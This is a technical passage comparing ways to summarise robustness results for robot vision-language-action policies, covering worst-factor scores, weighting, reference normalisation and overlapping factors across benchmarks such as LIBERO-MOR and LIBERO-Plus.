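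Setting a pass mark for each measure is one way to prevent good results on some measures from hiding a collapse on another. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) proposes a test for industrial robots with five requirements, all of which a policy must meet: at least 92 per cent successful grasps, no collisions, at most 3 per cent dropped objects, and limits on cycle time and missed grasps relative to a baseline. ROBOGATE also has a weighted score from 0 to 100, but a policy with one collision fails whatever its score. The test can't rank policies that all fail badly. Seven VLAs, including a version of GR00T N1.6 that succeeded in 97.65 per cent of episodes on a LIBERO suite, completed none of its 68 scenarios.

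### What one collapse does to each summary

Let S₍₁₎ ≤ S₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ S₍ₙ₎ be a policy's success rates on the n factors, sorted from worst to best. Several summaries use this list:

- The arithmetic mean is (S₍₁₎ + … + S₍ₙ₎) / n, and the median is the middle value.
- The geometric mean is (S₍₁₎ × … × S₍ₙ₎)^(1/n).
- The mean of the worst k factors is (S₍₁₎ + … + S₍ₖ₎) / k. In finance, the average over the worst share of outcomes is known as conditional value at risk.
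- Worst-factor success is S₍₁₎.
- A count gives the number of factors below a chosen threshold.

Worst-cell success uses the rates at individual severity levels instead of this list.

These summaries differ in how much they reflect OpenVLA-OFT's collapse under one factor. The policy averages 48.6 per cent in LIBERO-MOR but only 0.3 per cent with distractor instructions, which add irrelevant clauses to the original instruction. It scores about 60 per cent on each of the other three language factors. The table compares its measured results with what they would be if it also scored 60 per cent at every level of distractor instructions (own calculation from the rates published by Chen and colleagues).

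| Summary | With 60% on distractor instructions | As measured |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (%) | 51.3 | 48.6 |
| Median (%) | 59.4 | 58.6 |
| Geometric mean (%) | 49.0 | 38.7 |
| Mean of worst five factors (%) | 29.7 | 22.7 |
| Worst factor (%) | 22.2 | 0.3 |
| Worst cell (%) | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Factors below 50% | 8 | 9 |

The median barely changes when a policy collapses under one factor. With 22 factors, it depends only on the 11th and 12th ranked values, so a policy could fail completely on its ten worst factors without changing it. The median is useful for describing a typical factor, but it is the worst summary in the table for finding a collapse.

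The geometric mean falls by more than ten points because it multiplies the rates, so a value near zero pulls the result down sharply. It is also unstable near zero. OpenVLA-OFT's 0.3 per cent comes from two successes in 600 episodes, and if those two episodes had also failed, its geometric mean would be zero instead of 38.7. A policy with 38.7 per cent on every factor would get the same score, so the geometric mean alone can't show whether there was a collapse.

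When a policy collapses under one factor, the mean of the worst five factors falls more than the ordinary mean, but it still averages the collapse with four other results. It is most useful for policies with several serious weaknesses, because the minimum can't distinguish them from policies with only one.

Worst-factor success shows the collapse most clearly if the paper also names the factor. It leaves out the other 21 factors, so a policy could improve on all of them without raising its score.

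Worst-cell success hardly changes here, because OpenVLA-OFT was already at 1.5 per cent under the strongest defocus blur. The metric detects a failure at one severity level that the average over levels would hide. Its drawback is that many policies score near zero. At least five of the seven in LIBERO-MOR have a cell at 1 per cent or below (own count), and the score doesn't show whether a policy has one such cell or ten.

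The number of factors below 50 per cent is easy to explain to a buyer, but a factor at 49 per cent counts the same as one at 0.3 per cent. The number also depends heavily on the threshold.

### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-factor success is closely related to worst-group accuracy, a measure for classifiers that *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa et al., 2019) brought into wide use. One of the paper's datasets, Waterbirds, shows land birds and waterbirds against land or water backgrounds. Most waterbirds in the training pictures have water behind them, so a classifier can do well on average by relying on the background, yet fail on waterbirds against land. Measuring accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background reveals that failure.

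*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) defines worst-group accuracy as the lowest accuracy of any group. The paper recommends it as a guide to performance when most of the test data come from the hardest group. Following Sagawa and colleagues, it also uses worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep.

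This interpretation carries over to robots. For non-negative weights w that add up to 1,

min_f S(p, f) = min_w Σ_f w_f S(p, f)

because an average can't be lower than its smallest term, and putting all the weight on the worst factor reaches that term. Worst-factor success is therefore a floor for every possible mix of the factors, as long as only one factor applies in each episode and the severity levels are equally common. Worst-cell success is a floor even if the mix of severity levels changes.

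Neither LIBERO-MOR nor LIBERO-Plus cites this work or ranks policies by their worst factor, so the worst-factor scores below are own calculations.

### π0.5, TBD-VLA and GR00T-N1.7

The next table applies the summaries to three policies in LIBERO-MOR. The means and domain averages come from Chen and colleagues, and the other rows were calculated for this report from their results for each factor and severity level. A domain is one of their five groups of factors, such as vision or language.

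| Summary | π0.5 | TBD-VLA | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (%) | 62.7 | 59.5 | 57.4 |
| Median (%) | 68.3 | 65.1 | 60.7 |
| Geometric mean (%) | 60.9 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| Worst domain (%) | 56.2 | 49.7 | 53.5 |
| Mean of worst five factors (%) | 41.4 | 40.3 | 41.3 |
| Worst factor (%) | 33.2 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Worst cell (%) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| Factors below 50% | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Factors below 40% | 2 | 3 | 2 |
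| Factors below 35% | 2 | 0 | 0 |

π0.5 leads on the mean, the median and the geometric mean but comes last on the worst factor and the worst cell. Its two weakest factors are defocus blur, at 33.2 per cent, and motion blur, at 33.3. Under the strongest defocus blur it failed in all 200 episodes, while TBD-VLA succeeded in 55.5 per cent and GR00T-N1.7 in 47.0 per cent. So the policy with the highest average is useless in a condition that the other two can handle about half the time.

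TBD-VLA almost never succeeds when all the joint and hand readings are missing, whereas π0.5 still succeeds in 70.5 per cent of episodes and GR00T-N1.7 in 64.5 per cent. GR00T-N1.7 does worst when the reported hand pose is noisy, but it still succeeds in 16.5 per cent of episodes at the strongest setting, and the other two succeed in only about twice as many.

The differences in worst-factor success are small. TBD-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 are half a point apart, which is three episodes out of 600, and the later section on episode counts discusses how far such gaps can be trusted. The failures of π0.5 and TBD-VLA at single settings are much clearer, but the means don't show them. These failures make π0.5 a poor choice for someone who expects the camera to go out of focus, and TBD-VLA a poor choice for someone with unreliable joint sensors.

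Which of two policies ranks higher on the mean of its worst k factors can depend on k. GR00T-N1.7 leads for k from 1 to 4, and π0.5 leads from 5 upwards (own calculation). There is no natural choice of k, so a benchmark should either fix it before the results are known or publish the mean for every k.

Averaging factors within each domain before taking the minimum lets high scores make up for much of a collapse under one factor. π0.5 has the highest worst-domain score of the three policies because its two low blur results are averaged with its other vision results, across ten factors in all. OpenVLA-OFT is a more extreme case. It almost never succeeds with distractor instructions but still scores 45.4 per cent on language, so its worst domain is the robot's sense of its own position, at 41.7 per cent.

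Another approach counts the factors on which one policy beats another, in the tradition of Condorcet's voting method, which the Handbook includes. π0.5 beats TBD-VLA on 18 of 22 factors and GR00T-N1.7 on 19 (own count). This method is non-compensatory because the size of a win doesn't matter, which is also why it doesn't reveal a collapse. π0.5 beats TBD-VLA by one point when objects change weight and friction, and that win counts as much as its 31.5-point loss under defocus blur.

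RoboCasa-Shift shows a similar pattern with one policy, GR00T N1.5, and only four factors. Over its twelve perturbed conditions, the policy succeeds in 54.9 per cent of episodes. Under blur, the worst factor, it succeeds in 25.8 per cent (own calculation from the counts in Wang, Liu and colleagues). At the strongest blur it never succeeds in 80 episodes, while at the strongest lighting change it succeeds in 57 of 80.

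### When the mean and the minimum agree

In LIBERO-Plus, the choice between mean and minimum hardly affects the ranking. In the analysis Fei and colleagues did before filtering the variants, the two summaries rank ten policies in the same order, except that the last two, OpenVLA and WorldVLA, swap places. In the final benchmark, UniVLA and NORA, seventh and eighth by total score, also swap places (own calculation).

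One reason is that these policies share their weaknesses. All ten do worst when either the camera or the robot's starting pose changes, and the policies that do better on their worst factor also tend to do better elsewhere. In LIBERO-MOR, by contrast, one policy fails under blur, another without joint readings and another with longer instructions, so the average and the minimum depend on different things. The ten policies were also tested on only seven factors, which gives the worst one more influence on the mean.

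The mean hides a collapse under one factor even where the rankings agree. UniVLA averages 46.4 per cent over the seven LIBERO-Plus factors but scores only 4.3 per cent when the camera moves.

In IndustrialVLA-Bench, Wang and colleagues also found that five of six policies did worst when the camera or robot was changed. Averaged over the six policies, success was 58.3 per cent with a changed camera and 95.4 per cent with changed lighting. π0.5 had the highest average, although it was not the best on every factor. They attribute its high average to the lack of a single dominant weakness.

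A training experiment in LIBERO-Plus raised the mean score but not success under the worst factor. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings with varied conditions. Its total score is 79.5 per cent, compared with 69.6 for standard OpenVLA-OFT, but its worst-factor success is 30.3 per cent, slightly below the standard version's 31.9. The worst factor for both is the robot's starting pose.

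The training data explain most of this, because they covered changes in the camera, lighting, background, instructions, image noise and surrounding objects, but not in the robot's starting pose. Compared with the version that Fei and colleagues started from, success with a changed camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, while success with a changed starting pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. A developer who looked only at the total would see a large improvement in robustness and could miss that the most serious weakness remained.

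### Objections to worst-case scores

Worst-factor success depends on which factors a benchmark includes. Adding a factor can lower the minimum but never raise it, so benchmarks with more factors tend to give lower scores, and scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable. If LIBERO-MOR had left out its two blur factors, π0.5's worst result would be 42.8 per cent, for occlusion, and π0.5 would rank above TBD-VLA and GR00T-N1.7 (own calculation). The mean also depends on the choice of factors, and benchmark designers can raise it by adding mild ones. Unlike the mean, the minimum doesn't change when they include two near-copies of the same factor.

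A benchmark can also hide a collapse by grouping different changes under one factor. LIBERO-Plus treats moved targets and added objects as a single factor, layout, although Fei and colleagues found that moved targets did much more harm to several policies. Splitting a factor into equally weighted parts leaves a policy's overall result on that factor unchanged but can lower its lowest factor score. Worst-group accuracy can miss a collapse too, because conditions can change within a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* reports that a method called PDE has slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the paper's own method on the original Waterbirds data, but that PDE's accuracy drops by about 34.7 per cent when the mix of species in the minority group changes.

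A single setting that is too harsh or impossible can also decide the score. In LIBERO-Plus, the worst-cell score of the four reference policies is zero by construction, because Level 5 contains only variants that they all failed. LIBERO-MOR makes instructions ambiguous by removing words that describe the target, but still judges success by the original goal. Some episodes may therefore lack the information needed to succeed, and ambiguous instructions are among TBD-VLA's three worst factors.

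A policy's collapse is stronger evidence against it when another policy copes with the same setting. Under the defocus blur that reduces π0.5 to zero, TBD-VLA succeeds more than half the time. With distractor instructions, OpenVLA-OFT scores 0.3 per cent and π0.5 scores 69.5 per cent. When every policy fails, the evidence against any one of them is weaker, because the setting may be impossible or just unsolved so far. Having a person control the robot with the same corrupted inputs could help to tell which.

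The minimum also ignores how often a factor occurs. If severe defocus affects one working day in a thousand, a buyer may prefer π0.5 for its better results on the other days. When the frequencies are known, an average weighted by them is the right summary. When they aren't known, or when the robot may be stuck in one condition for a long time, the minimum is more informative. The danger of a collapse also depends on whether the robot can detect the problem and stop. Blur is fairly easy to detect automatically, so a collapse under blur may be less dangerous than one under a subtle change in camera angle.

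Because of these problems, a worst-factor score works better as a warning next to the mean than as the only basis for a ranking. The figures fit in a short phrase, such as "62.7 per cent on average, 33.2 per cent under defocus blur, and 0 per cent at its strongest setting".

### Why combined perturbations can be worse than the worst factor

If only one factor changes in each episode, a policy's success rate over any mixture of those episodes is at least its worst-factor success. The rate can fall lower when several factors change in the same episode, as may happen in a real workplace if the light changes on the same day that someone bumps the camera.

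In COLOSSEUM, single perturbations lowered success by about 30 to 50 per cent, while applying all of them together lowered it by at least 75 per cent for the four policies trained on its tasks. Pumacay and colleagues point out that no single factor had a very large effect on RVT and PerAct, the two policies that use 3D information, but the combination did. A summary of the single-factor results would have made both look fairly robust.

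Most of this loss comes from a lack of suitable training data, but part of it comes from the tasks themselves becoming harder. When Pumacay and colleagues trained PerAct on fully perturbed scenes, its success in such scenes rose by 21.1 points to 27.5 per cent, still below its 34.5 per cent success in clean scenes.

Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT on pairs of factors in LIBERO-Plus, running 2,000 trials per condition. They left out language because the policy largely ignores it. For all 15 pairs of the remaining six factors, success was lower with both factors changed than with either changed alone. Success was 57.3 per cent with a changed camera, 39.1 per cent with a changed robot start, and 19.1 per cent with both.

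To test whether two factors make each other worse, Fei and colleagues calculate a covariance among the successful episodes. It is negative exactly when

s_AB / s₀ < (s_A / s₀) × (s_B / s₀)

where s₀ is clean success, s_A and s_B are the rates under each factor alone, and s_AB is the rate under both (own derivation). In other words, the policy keeps less of its success under the pair than it would if the two losses simply multiplied. Fei and colleagues report a negative result for every pair, and 12 of the 15 are statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

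The most striking pair is background and camera. Changing the background alone leaves success at 85.8 per cent, the mildest effect of the six factors. But changing it as well as the camera lowers success from 57.3 per cent with the camera change alone to 37.7 per cent. If the two losses multiplied, success would be 50.6 per cent (own calculation, assuming the 97.1 per cent clean success in the main results). A factor that looks nearly harmless in a single-factor table can therefore matter a lot when another factor also changes.

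Averages also don't show whether different factors make a policy fail in the same episodes. Suppose a policy succeeds from 75 per cent of starting positions under each of two factors, tested separately. It passes both tests from 75 per cent of positions if it fails from the same ones each time, but from only 50 per cent if the failures don't overlap. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (Sawada and Kasahara, 2026) introduces LIBERO-CTRL, a benchmark built to measure this overlap and to test the factors in combination.

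LIBERO-CTRL has 400 fixed configurations, each with a task, a starting state and settings for six factors: camera, lighting, robot pose, image quality, movement errors and instruction wording. A policy attempts each configuration seven times per severity level, once under each factor and once under all six together with the same settings. Sawada and Kasahara then compare two rates:

- S_conj is the share of configurations in which the policy succeeds under every factor separately. It can't exceed worst-factor success.
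- S_sim is the share in which it succeeds with all six factors at once.

S_sim and S_conj differ because of two opposite changes. In an "emergent failure", the policy succeeds under every factor separately but fails under the combination. In a "compensated success", it fails under at least one factor alone but succeeds under the combination. This sense of "compensated" is unrelated to compensation in an average. If R_e is the share of configurations with emergent failures and R_c the share with compensated successes, then S_sim − S_conj = R_c − R_e, so the two changes can cancel out.

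Changes in outcome often largely cancel in the difference between S_sim and S_conj. Across six policies and three severity levels, the outcome changed in up to 34.5 per cent of configurations. In one case it changed in 29.0 per cent, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. For the policy VLA-JEPA at mild severity, 75 per cent of the failures under the combined factors were in configurations where it had survived every factor separately.

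Some of these changes might be due to chance, since several policies choose their actions partly at random. Sawada and Kasahara repeated the tests for those policies, and both rates stayed within a few percentage points. The rates are therefore stable, but the configurations that change may differ from one run to the next. Either way, a buyer can't tell from the published single-factor rates which configurations will fail under a combination, so a buyer who expects several problems at once has to test them together.

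### Successful episodes can still get worse

All the summaries so far count a clumsy success the same as a smooth one. *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) measures how the robot moves in LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, using only successful episodes. In one example, π0.5 drops a bowl after a camera change, picks it up again and puts it on the plate, which the benchmark records as a success.

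For each task, they compared the average movement in successful runs under perturbation with that in successful clean runs, then took the median change over each suite's ten tasks. The table shows two policies on the LIBERO-Spatial suite with a changed camera. VLANeXt is a VLA whose developers chose its design partly by its success on LIBERO-Plus. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, so more jerk means less smooth motion.

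| Measure | π0.5 | VLANeXt |
|---|---|---|
| Success with changed camera (%) | 69.7 | 68.0 |
| Change in duration (%) | +22.5 | +4.2 |
| Change in average jerk of the hand (%) | +24.1 | +3.2 |
| Change in total gripper movement (%) | +37.8 | +2.5 |

The success rates are almost equal, but π0.5's successful episodes became much slower and jerkier. Extra jerk can wear out an arm, and a robot that takes 22 per cent longer finishes fewer tasks per hour. Motion can also change where success hardly falls. With a new background, a condition that no worst-factor score would single out, π0.5 still succeeded in 97.1 per cent of episodes, compared with 98.8 per cent without perturbations. But its gripper movement rose by 26.4 per cent and its episodes took 10.3 per cent longer.

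Success and motion are only moderately related. Across 63 combinations of policy, suite and perturbation, Higham and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.56 between the loss of success and the rise in gripper movement, and 0.52 for duration. The length of the hand's path had almost no correlation with success. Motion also became less consistent when the camera changed, for every policy and suite they tested.

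Looking only at successful episodes can understate the changes. If a policy used to recover from a bad grasp and now fails instead, its clumsiest episodes drop out of the comparison and the remaining ones look smoother. Higham and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why some perturbations made successful motion more consistent. The percentages also compare each policy with its own unperturbed behaviour, so they don't show which of the two moves more smoothly. Total gripper movement is only a rough sign of repeated grasps, and counting dropped bowls directly would need a separate check for each task.

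## How does the weighting of factors change the ranking?

When one policy does better on some factors and another does better on others, the weights decide which of them ranks higher. Every average over factors has weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. The general form is

score(p) = Σ_f w_f S(p, f), with every w_f ≥ 0 and Σ_f w_f = 1

where w_f is the weight of factor f. A plain average over n factors sets every weight to 1/n. Worst-factor success is the extreme case in which each policy's weakest factor gets all the weight.

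### Weights that come from counting

LIBERO-MOR weights every factor equally, so a domain's weight depends on how many factors it contains. Vision has ten of the 22 factors and therefore 45.5 per cent of the score. Language has 18.2 per cent, the robot's sense of its own position and the execution of actions have 13.6 per cent each, and the environment has 9.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues state this. Still, treating motion blur and defocus blur as one factor would have roughly halved the weight of blur.

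The published totals for LIBERO-Plus are pooled averages, so factors with more test cases have more weight. Image noise has 16.0 per cent of the weight and background texture has 10.7 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT's pooled total is 69.6 per cent, while its macro-average, which weights all factors equally, is 71.4 per cent (own calculation).

These weights are partly a by-product of how Fei and colleagues filtered out easy variants. They started with 2,000 candidates for each factor and kept the fewest for background and lighting, which most of the stronger policies handle well. Factors that policies find hard therefore count for more in the published total, which is lower than the macro-average for all 11 policies in the final table. The difference is largest for UniVLA, with a macro-average of 45.8 per cent and a published total of 42.9 per cent, but the order of the policies is the same either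 way (own calculation).

Higham and colleagues chose the macro-average for their own tests on LIBERO-Plus because they ran two episodes per variant for six of the factors but only one for object layout. Pooling the episodes would have given each layout variant half the weight of any other variant. On the LIBERO-Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT's macro-average is 67.9 per cent and its pooled average would be 65.9 (own calculation).

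Averaging over severity levels also requires weights. LIBERO-MOR weights its three levels equally, although mild faults are presumably more common than severe ones in most workplaces. π0.5 leads TBD-VLA by 5.6 points at the mildest level but by only 1.3 at the strongest (own calculation), so giving mild settings more weight would increase its lead.

### Dividing by a reference changes the weights

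ImageNet-C's mCE looks like an equal average, but it is an average of ratios. If E(m, c) is classifier m's error on corruption c, averaged over the severities, then

mCE(m) = (1/n) Σ_c E(m, c) / E(ref, c) = K Σ_c w_c E(m, c)

w_c = [1 / E(ref, c)] / Σ_k [1 / E(ref, k)]

The constant K is the same for every classifier, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Each corruption's weight is inversely proportional to the reference classifier's error on it. With the AlexNet errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich list, brightness gets 9.1 per cent of the weight, JPEG compression 8.5 and impulse noise 5.6, while equal weighting would give each corruption 6.7 per cent (own calculation).

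Changing the reference can change the ranking even if the classifiers or policies stay the same. In this invented example, the two factor columns show failure rates in per cent and the last two columns show averages of ratios, so lower is better throughout.

| Policy | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Plain mean | Reference fails 20 and 90 | Reference fails 60 and 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60 | 35.0 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
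| B | 20 | 45 | 32.5 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

The first reference rarely fails on factor 1, which gives that factor 82 per cent of the weight and puts A ahead. The second fails equally often on both, so the weights are equal and B is ahead. A is ahead whenever factor 1 has more than 60 per cent of the weight, which happens when the reference fails more than 1.5 times as often on factor 2 as on factor 1.

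Dividing success rates by a reference's success rates has the opposite effect, because it gives the most weight to the factors where the reference does worst. Averaging StableVLA's radar scores, which divide by the best policy's average under each corruption, would also weight factors this way. UniVLA succeeds in only 1.8 per cent of LIBERO-MOR episodes with motion blur, so if UniVLA were the reference, motion blur alone would have 49 per cent of the weight and TBD-VLA would rank above π0.5. Dividing failure rates by UniVLA's failure rates instead leaves π0.5 ahead (own calculation).

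Researchers comparing computer speeds debated this in the 1980s. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, warned that the arithmetic mean of normalised results leads to mistaken conclusions and recommended the geometric mean. The geometric mean of ratios equals the ratio of geometric means, so the choice of reference can't affect the order. In the invented example, the geometric means of the failure rates are 24.5 for A and 30.0 for B, so A ranks ahead of B with any reference.

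Smith (1988) replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* that the geometric mean ranks computers consistently but is "consistently wrong", because it isn't proportional to the time a computer needs for its work. Smith used an example from Fleming and Wallace in which two programs make up 60 and 40 per cent of the work. Processor Y has the longest weighted average time of the three processors, 38 units against 28 and 32, but the lowest geometric mean. Smith advises combining the raw results first, with weights that represent shares of the workload, and normalising afterwards if at all.

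The advice also applies to robots when the total number of failures matters. If both factors in the example are equally common, B fails less often than A, and dividing each policy's average failure rate by the reference's average can't change that order. The geometric mean may still suit someone who wants to penalise a near-total failure on one factor, but it doesn't give the expected number of failures.

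### LIBERO-MOR with other weights

The table shows success rates in per cent for the five domains of LIBERO-MOR, from Chen and colleagues. The last column, calculated for this report, is the average of the five domains, weighted equally.

| Policy | Vision | Language | Own position | Action | Environment | Equal factors | Equal domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 56.2 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 67.6 | 76.4 | 62.7 | 66.3 |
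| TBD-VLA | 60.9 | 53.2 | 49.7 | 62.8 | 75.1 | 59.5 | 60.3 |
| CogACT | 57.3 | 55.2 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 73.8 | 58.3 | 60.1 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 57.1 | 55.0 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 72.1 | 57.4 | 58.7 |
| AVA-VLA | 51.2 | 43.8 | 39.8 | 52.4 | 64.9 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 47.6 | 45.4 | 41.7 | 54.4 | 62.2 | 48.6 | 50.2 |
| UniVLA | 31.2 | 46.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 54.9 | 39.7 | 44.2 |

Cutting vision's weight from 45.5 to 20 per cent leaves all seven policies in the same order. It nearly doubles π0.5's lead, because vision is the only domain where another policy beats π0.5. On vision alone, TBD-VLA comes first and π0.5 fourth.

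The vision weight at which π0.5 loses first place is easy to work out. TBD-VLA leads by 4.62 points on vision, and π0.5 leads by 8.67 on average over the other four domains. If those four share the remaining weight equally, the two policies tie when

v × 4.62 = (1 − v) × 8.67

which gives v = 0.65. The order of all seven policies holds for any vision weight between about 16 and 65 per cent (own calculation). Below that range, OpenVLA-OFT passes AVA-VLA, and below about 13 per cent CogACT passes TBD-VLA.

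π0.5 stays first if a buyer gives somewhat more weight to vision in general, but the 65 per cent threshold assumes that the ten vision factors have equal weight. TBD-VLA's advantage comes almost entirely from the two blur factors, where it leads by about 32 points each. Together these have 9.1 per cent of the weight in the benchmark. If their share roughly doubled, to a little over 17 per cent, and the other 20 factors shared the rest equally, TBD-VLA would overtake π0.5 (own calculation).

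### LIBERO-Plus with other weights

LIBERO-Plus has fewer factors and larger differences between them, so putting all the weight on one factor has a large effect on the ranking. The next table uses the success rates that Fei and colleagues measured before filtering the variants. The policies include π0-FAST, a version of π0 that compresses its actions into tokens, and a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained jointly on all four suites.

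| Weights | First place | Its rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT's rate (%) | OpenVLA-OFT's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal over seven factors | OpenVLA-OFT | 72.9 | 72.9 | 1 |
| Camera only | π0-FAST | 66.4 | 59.7 | 2 |
| Robot start only | UniVLA | 50.3 | 37.2 | 4 |
| Language only | OpenVLA-OFT, joint training | 83.6 | 81.5 | 2 |
| Light only | OpenVLA-OFT, joint training | 91.6 | 85.8 | 3 |
| Background only | OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 92.5 | 92.4 | 2 |
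| Noise only | π0 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 2 |
| Layout only | OpenVLA-OFT | 77.1 | 77.1 | 1 |

Six of the ten policies come first on at least one factor, so a developer could choose weights that favor any of these six. This is a good reason to fix the weights before seeing the scores. UniVLA is the most striking example. It ranks seventh with equal weights and almost never succeeds when the camera is changed, but it ranks first when the robot starts in a different pose.

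A policy can come first on one factor and still be an implausible overall winner. UniVLA needs about 72 per cent of the weight on robot start to come first overall, and π0-FAST needs about 65 per cent on camera, if the other six factors share the remaining weight equally (own calculation). OpenVLA-OFT stays first under a wide range of weightings because it is near the top on almost every factor.

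### When no choice of weights matters

One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every factor and better on at least one. In that case

score(A) − score(B) = Σ_f w_f [S(A, f) − S(B, f)] ≥ 0

for every choice of weights, because no term in the sum is negative. In LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT dominates OpenVLA and WorldVLA, and the version without a wrist camera dominates NORA (own calculation). A buyer who cares only about success under these seven factors can drop the three dominated policies without discussing weights at all.

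Whether one policy dominates another depends on how finely a benchmark divides its results. π0.5 beats OpenVLA-OFT in all five LIBERO-MOR domains but not on all 22 factors. Under defocus blur, OpenVLA-OFT scores 35.5 per cent and π0.5 scores 33.2. π0.5 beats UniVLA on all 22 factors, but UniVLA is ahead in three of the 66 combinations of factor and level, all at the strongest level (own calculation). With more results to compare, the weaker policy is more likely to win at least one, if only by luck.

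A policy that no other policy dominates may still not rank first under any weighting. CogACT beats π0.5 on vision, and it beats TBD-VLA on language and the robot's sense of its own position, so neither dominates it. However, the average of π0.5's and TBD-VLA's rates is higher than CogACT's rate in every domain, so at least one of the two must score higher than CogACT whatever the domain weights. CogACT dominates GR00T-N1.7, AVA-VLA, OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA at this level, so only π0.5 or TBD-VLA can rank first (own calculation).

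### Reporting how much a ranking depends on the weights

The crossover weight, such as the 65 per cent for vision, is the simplest to report, but it shows only the effect of changing one weight at a time. A more general check is to draw many random sets of weights and count how often each policy ranks first. Drawing an independent number for each factor from the same exponential distribution, then dividing each number by their total, makes every set of non-negative weights equally likely.

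For two policies, the answer sometimes has an exact formula. Suppose B beats A on only one factor, by g points, and A beats B on the others by d₁, d₂, …, d_k points. The share of all possible weightings in which B scores higher is

[g / (g + d₁)] × [g / (g + d₂)] × … × [g / (g + d_k)]

The following comparisons are our own derivation. For TBD-VLA against π0.5 over the five domains, g is 4.62 and the d values are 13.54, 15.00, 4.78 and 1.34, so TBD-VLA wins for 2.3 per cent of weightings. In LIBERO-Plus, UniVLA beats OpenVLA-OFT for fewer than one weighting in a thousand, even though it comes first on robot start. RIPT-VLA, a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained further with reinforcement learning, beats OpenVLA-OFT for about 5 per cent of weightings.

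The result also depends on whether the random weights are given to domains or to individual factors. If all 22 LIBERO-MOR factors have random weights instead of the five domains, TBD-VLA beats π0.5 under about 14 per cent of weightings (own calculation). Blur can then count for more than a fifth of the vision domain, which is impossible when only the domains have random weights.

These percentages describe how sensitive a ranking is to the weights, not the probability that a policy is better in a real workplace. Under a uniform draw, a site with constant blur and no other problems is as likely as a site with a mix of all the problems. If a buyer knows that camera faults make up 10 to 30 per cent of the problems, drawing the camera-fault weight only from that range gives a more useful answer. Publishing the full table of success rates lets each buyer do this.

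### Factors that count one weakness twice

Two factors overlap when robustness to one tends to come with robustness to the other. Averaging overlapping factors equally gives extra weight to the weakness they share. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) presents a way to measure the overlap between image corruptions.

They train three copies of the same network: one on clean images, one with corruption c₁ added to part of its training images, and one with c₂. Their measure of robustness, R, is the retention of clean accuracy. The overlapping score is then

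O = max{0, ½ [ (R₂(m₁) − R₂(m₀)) / (R₂(m₂) − R₂(m₀)) + (R₁(m₂) − R₁(m₀)) / (R₁(m₁) − R₁(m₀)) ]}

Here R₂(m₁) is the robustness to c₂ of the network trained with c₁, and m₀ is the network trained on clean images. The first fraction is the gain in robustness to c₂ from training with c₁, divided by the gain from training with c₂ itself. The second fraction is the same with c₁ and c₂ swapped. The score is 1 for two identical corruptions and 0 if training with either one is no help against the other.

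In ImageNet-C, the three kinds of noise overlap strongly, and noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression overlap significantly. Laugros and colleagues therefore split the 15 corruptions into the eight that overlap most (noise, blur and pixelation) and the other seven. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with four networks trained to be more robust. They also tested the networks on two corruptions that don't overlap with any in ImageNet-C: a border of uniform colour around the image and a uniform square over part of it. The table gives corruption errors relative to AlexNet, so lower is better.

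| Network | Eight overlapping corruptions | Other seven | Border | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 81 | 73 | 53 | 63 |
| SIN+IN | 71 | 68 | 56 | 69 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 | 50 | 63 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 | 58 | 71 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 | 60 | 72 |

ANT improves on the ordinary network by 21 points on the eight overlapping corruptions and by only 5 on the other seven. It beats AugMix over all 15, but AugMix would rank higher if those seven had more than two thirds of the weight (own calculation). DeepAugment has the best score on both groups and the worst on the border and the square. Laugros and colleagues suggest adding a corruption to a benchmark only if it doesn't overlap with any already there. A follow-up, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021), proposes a weaker condition, that no corruption should overlap with the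 rest of the benchmark much more than another does.

LIBERO-MOR seems to have overlapping factors too. For the five policies whose results for both factors are fully legible, success under brightness changes and under shadow differs by at most 4 points. Success under motion blur and under defocus blur differs by less than a point for π0.5, TBD-VLA and GR00T-N1.7, but by 17 points for UniVLA. Merging each pair into one factor would raise π0.5's lead over TBD-VLA from 3.2 to 4.7 points. If the benchmark instead had five blur factors, and the gap between these two policies on each equalled their average gap on the present two, TBD-VLA would come first (own calculation). Five is plausible, because the software package that supplied StableVLA's corruptions includes five kinds of blur.

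Similar success rates across a few policies are weak evidence that factors overlap, since the policies share much of their training data. The method of Laugros and colleagues is more direct but takes a lot of computation. Their scores for ImageNet-C required thirty small networks and two weeks on one graphics processor, and VLAs need far more computation to train. Overlap is also not always a fault. If a robot's camera often moves or loses focus, giving blur extra weight may reflect real conditions better than weighting every distinct kind of problem equally.

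### Ranking by places instead of success rates

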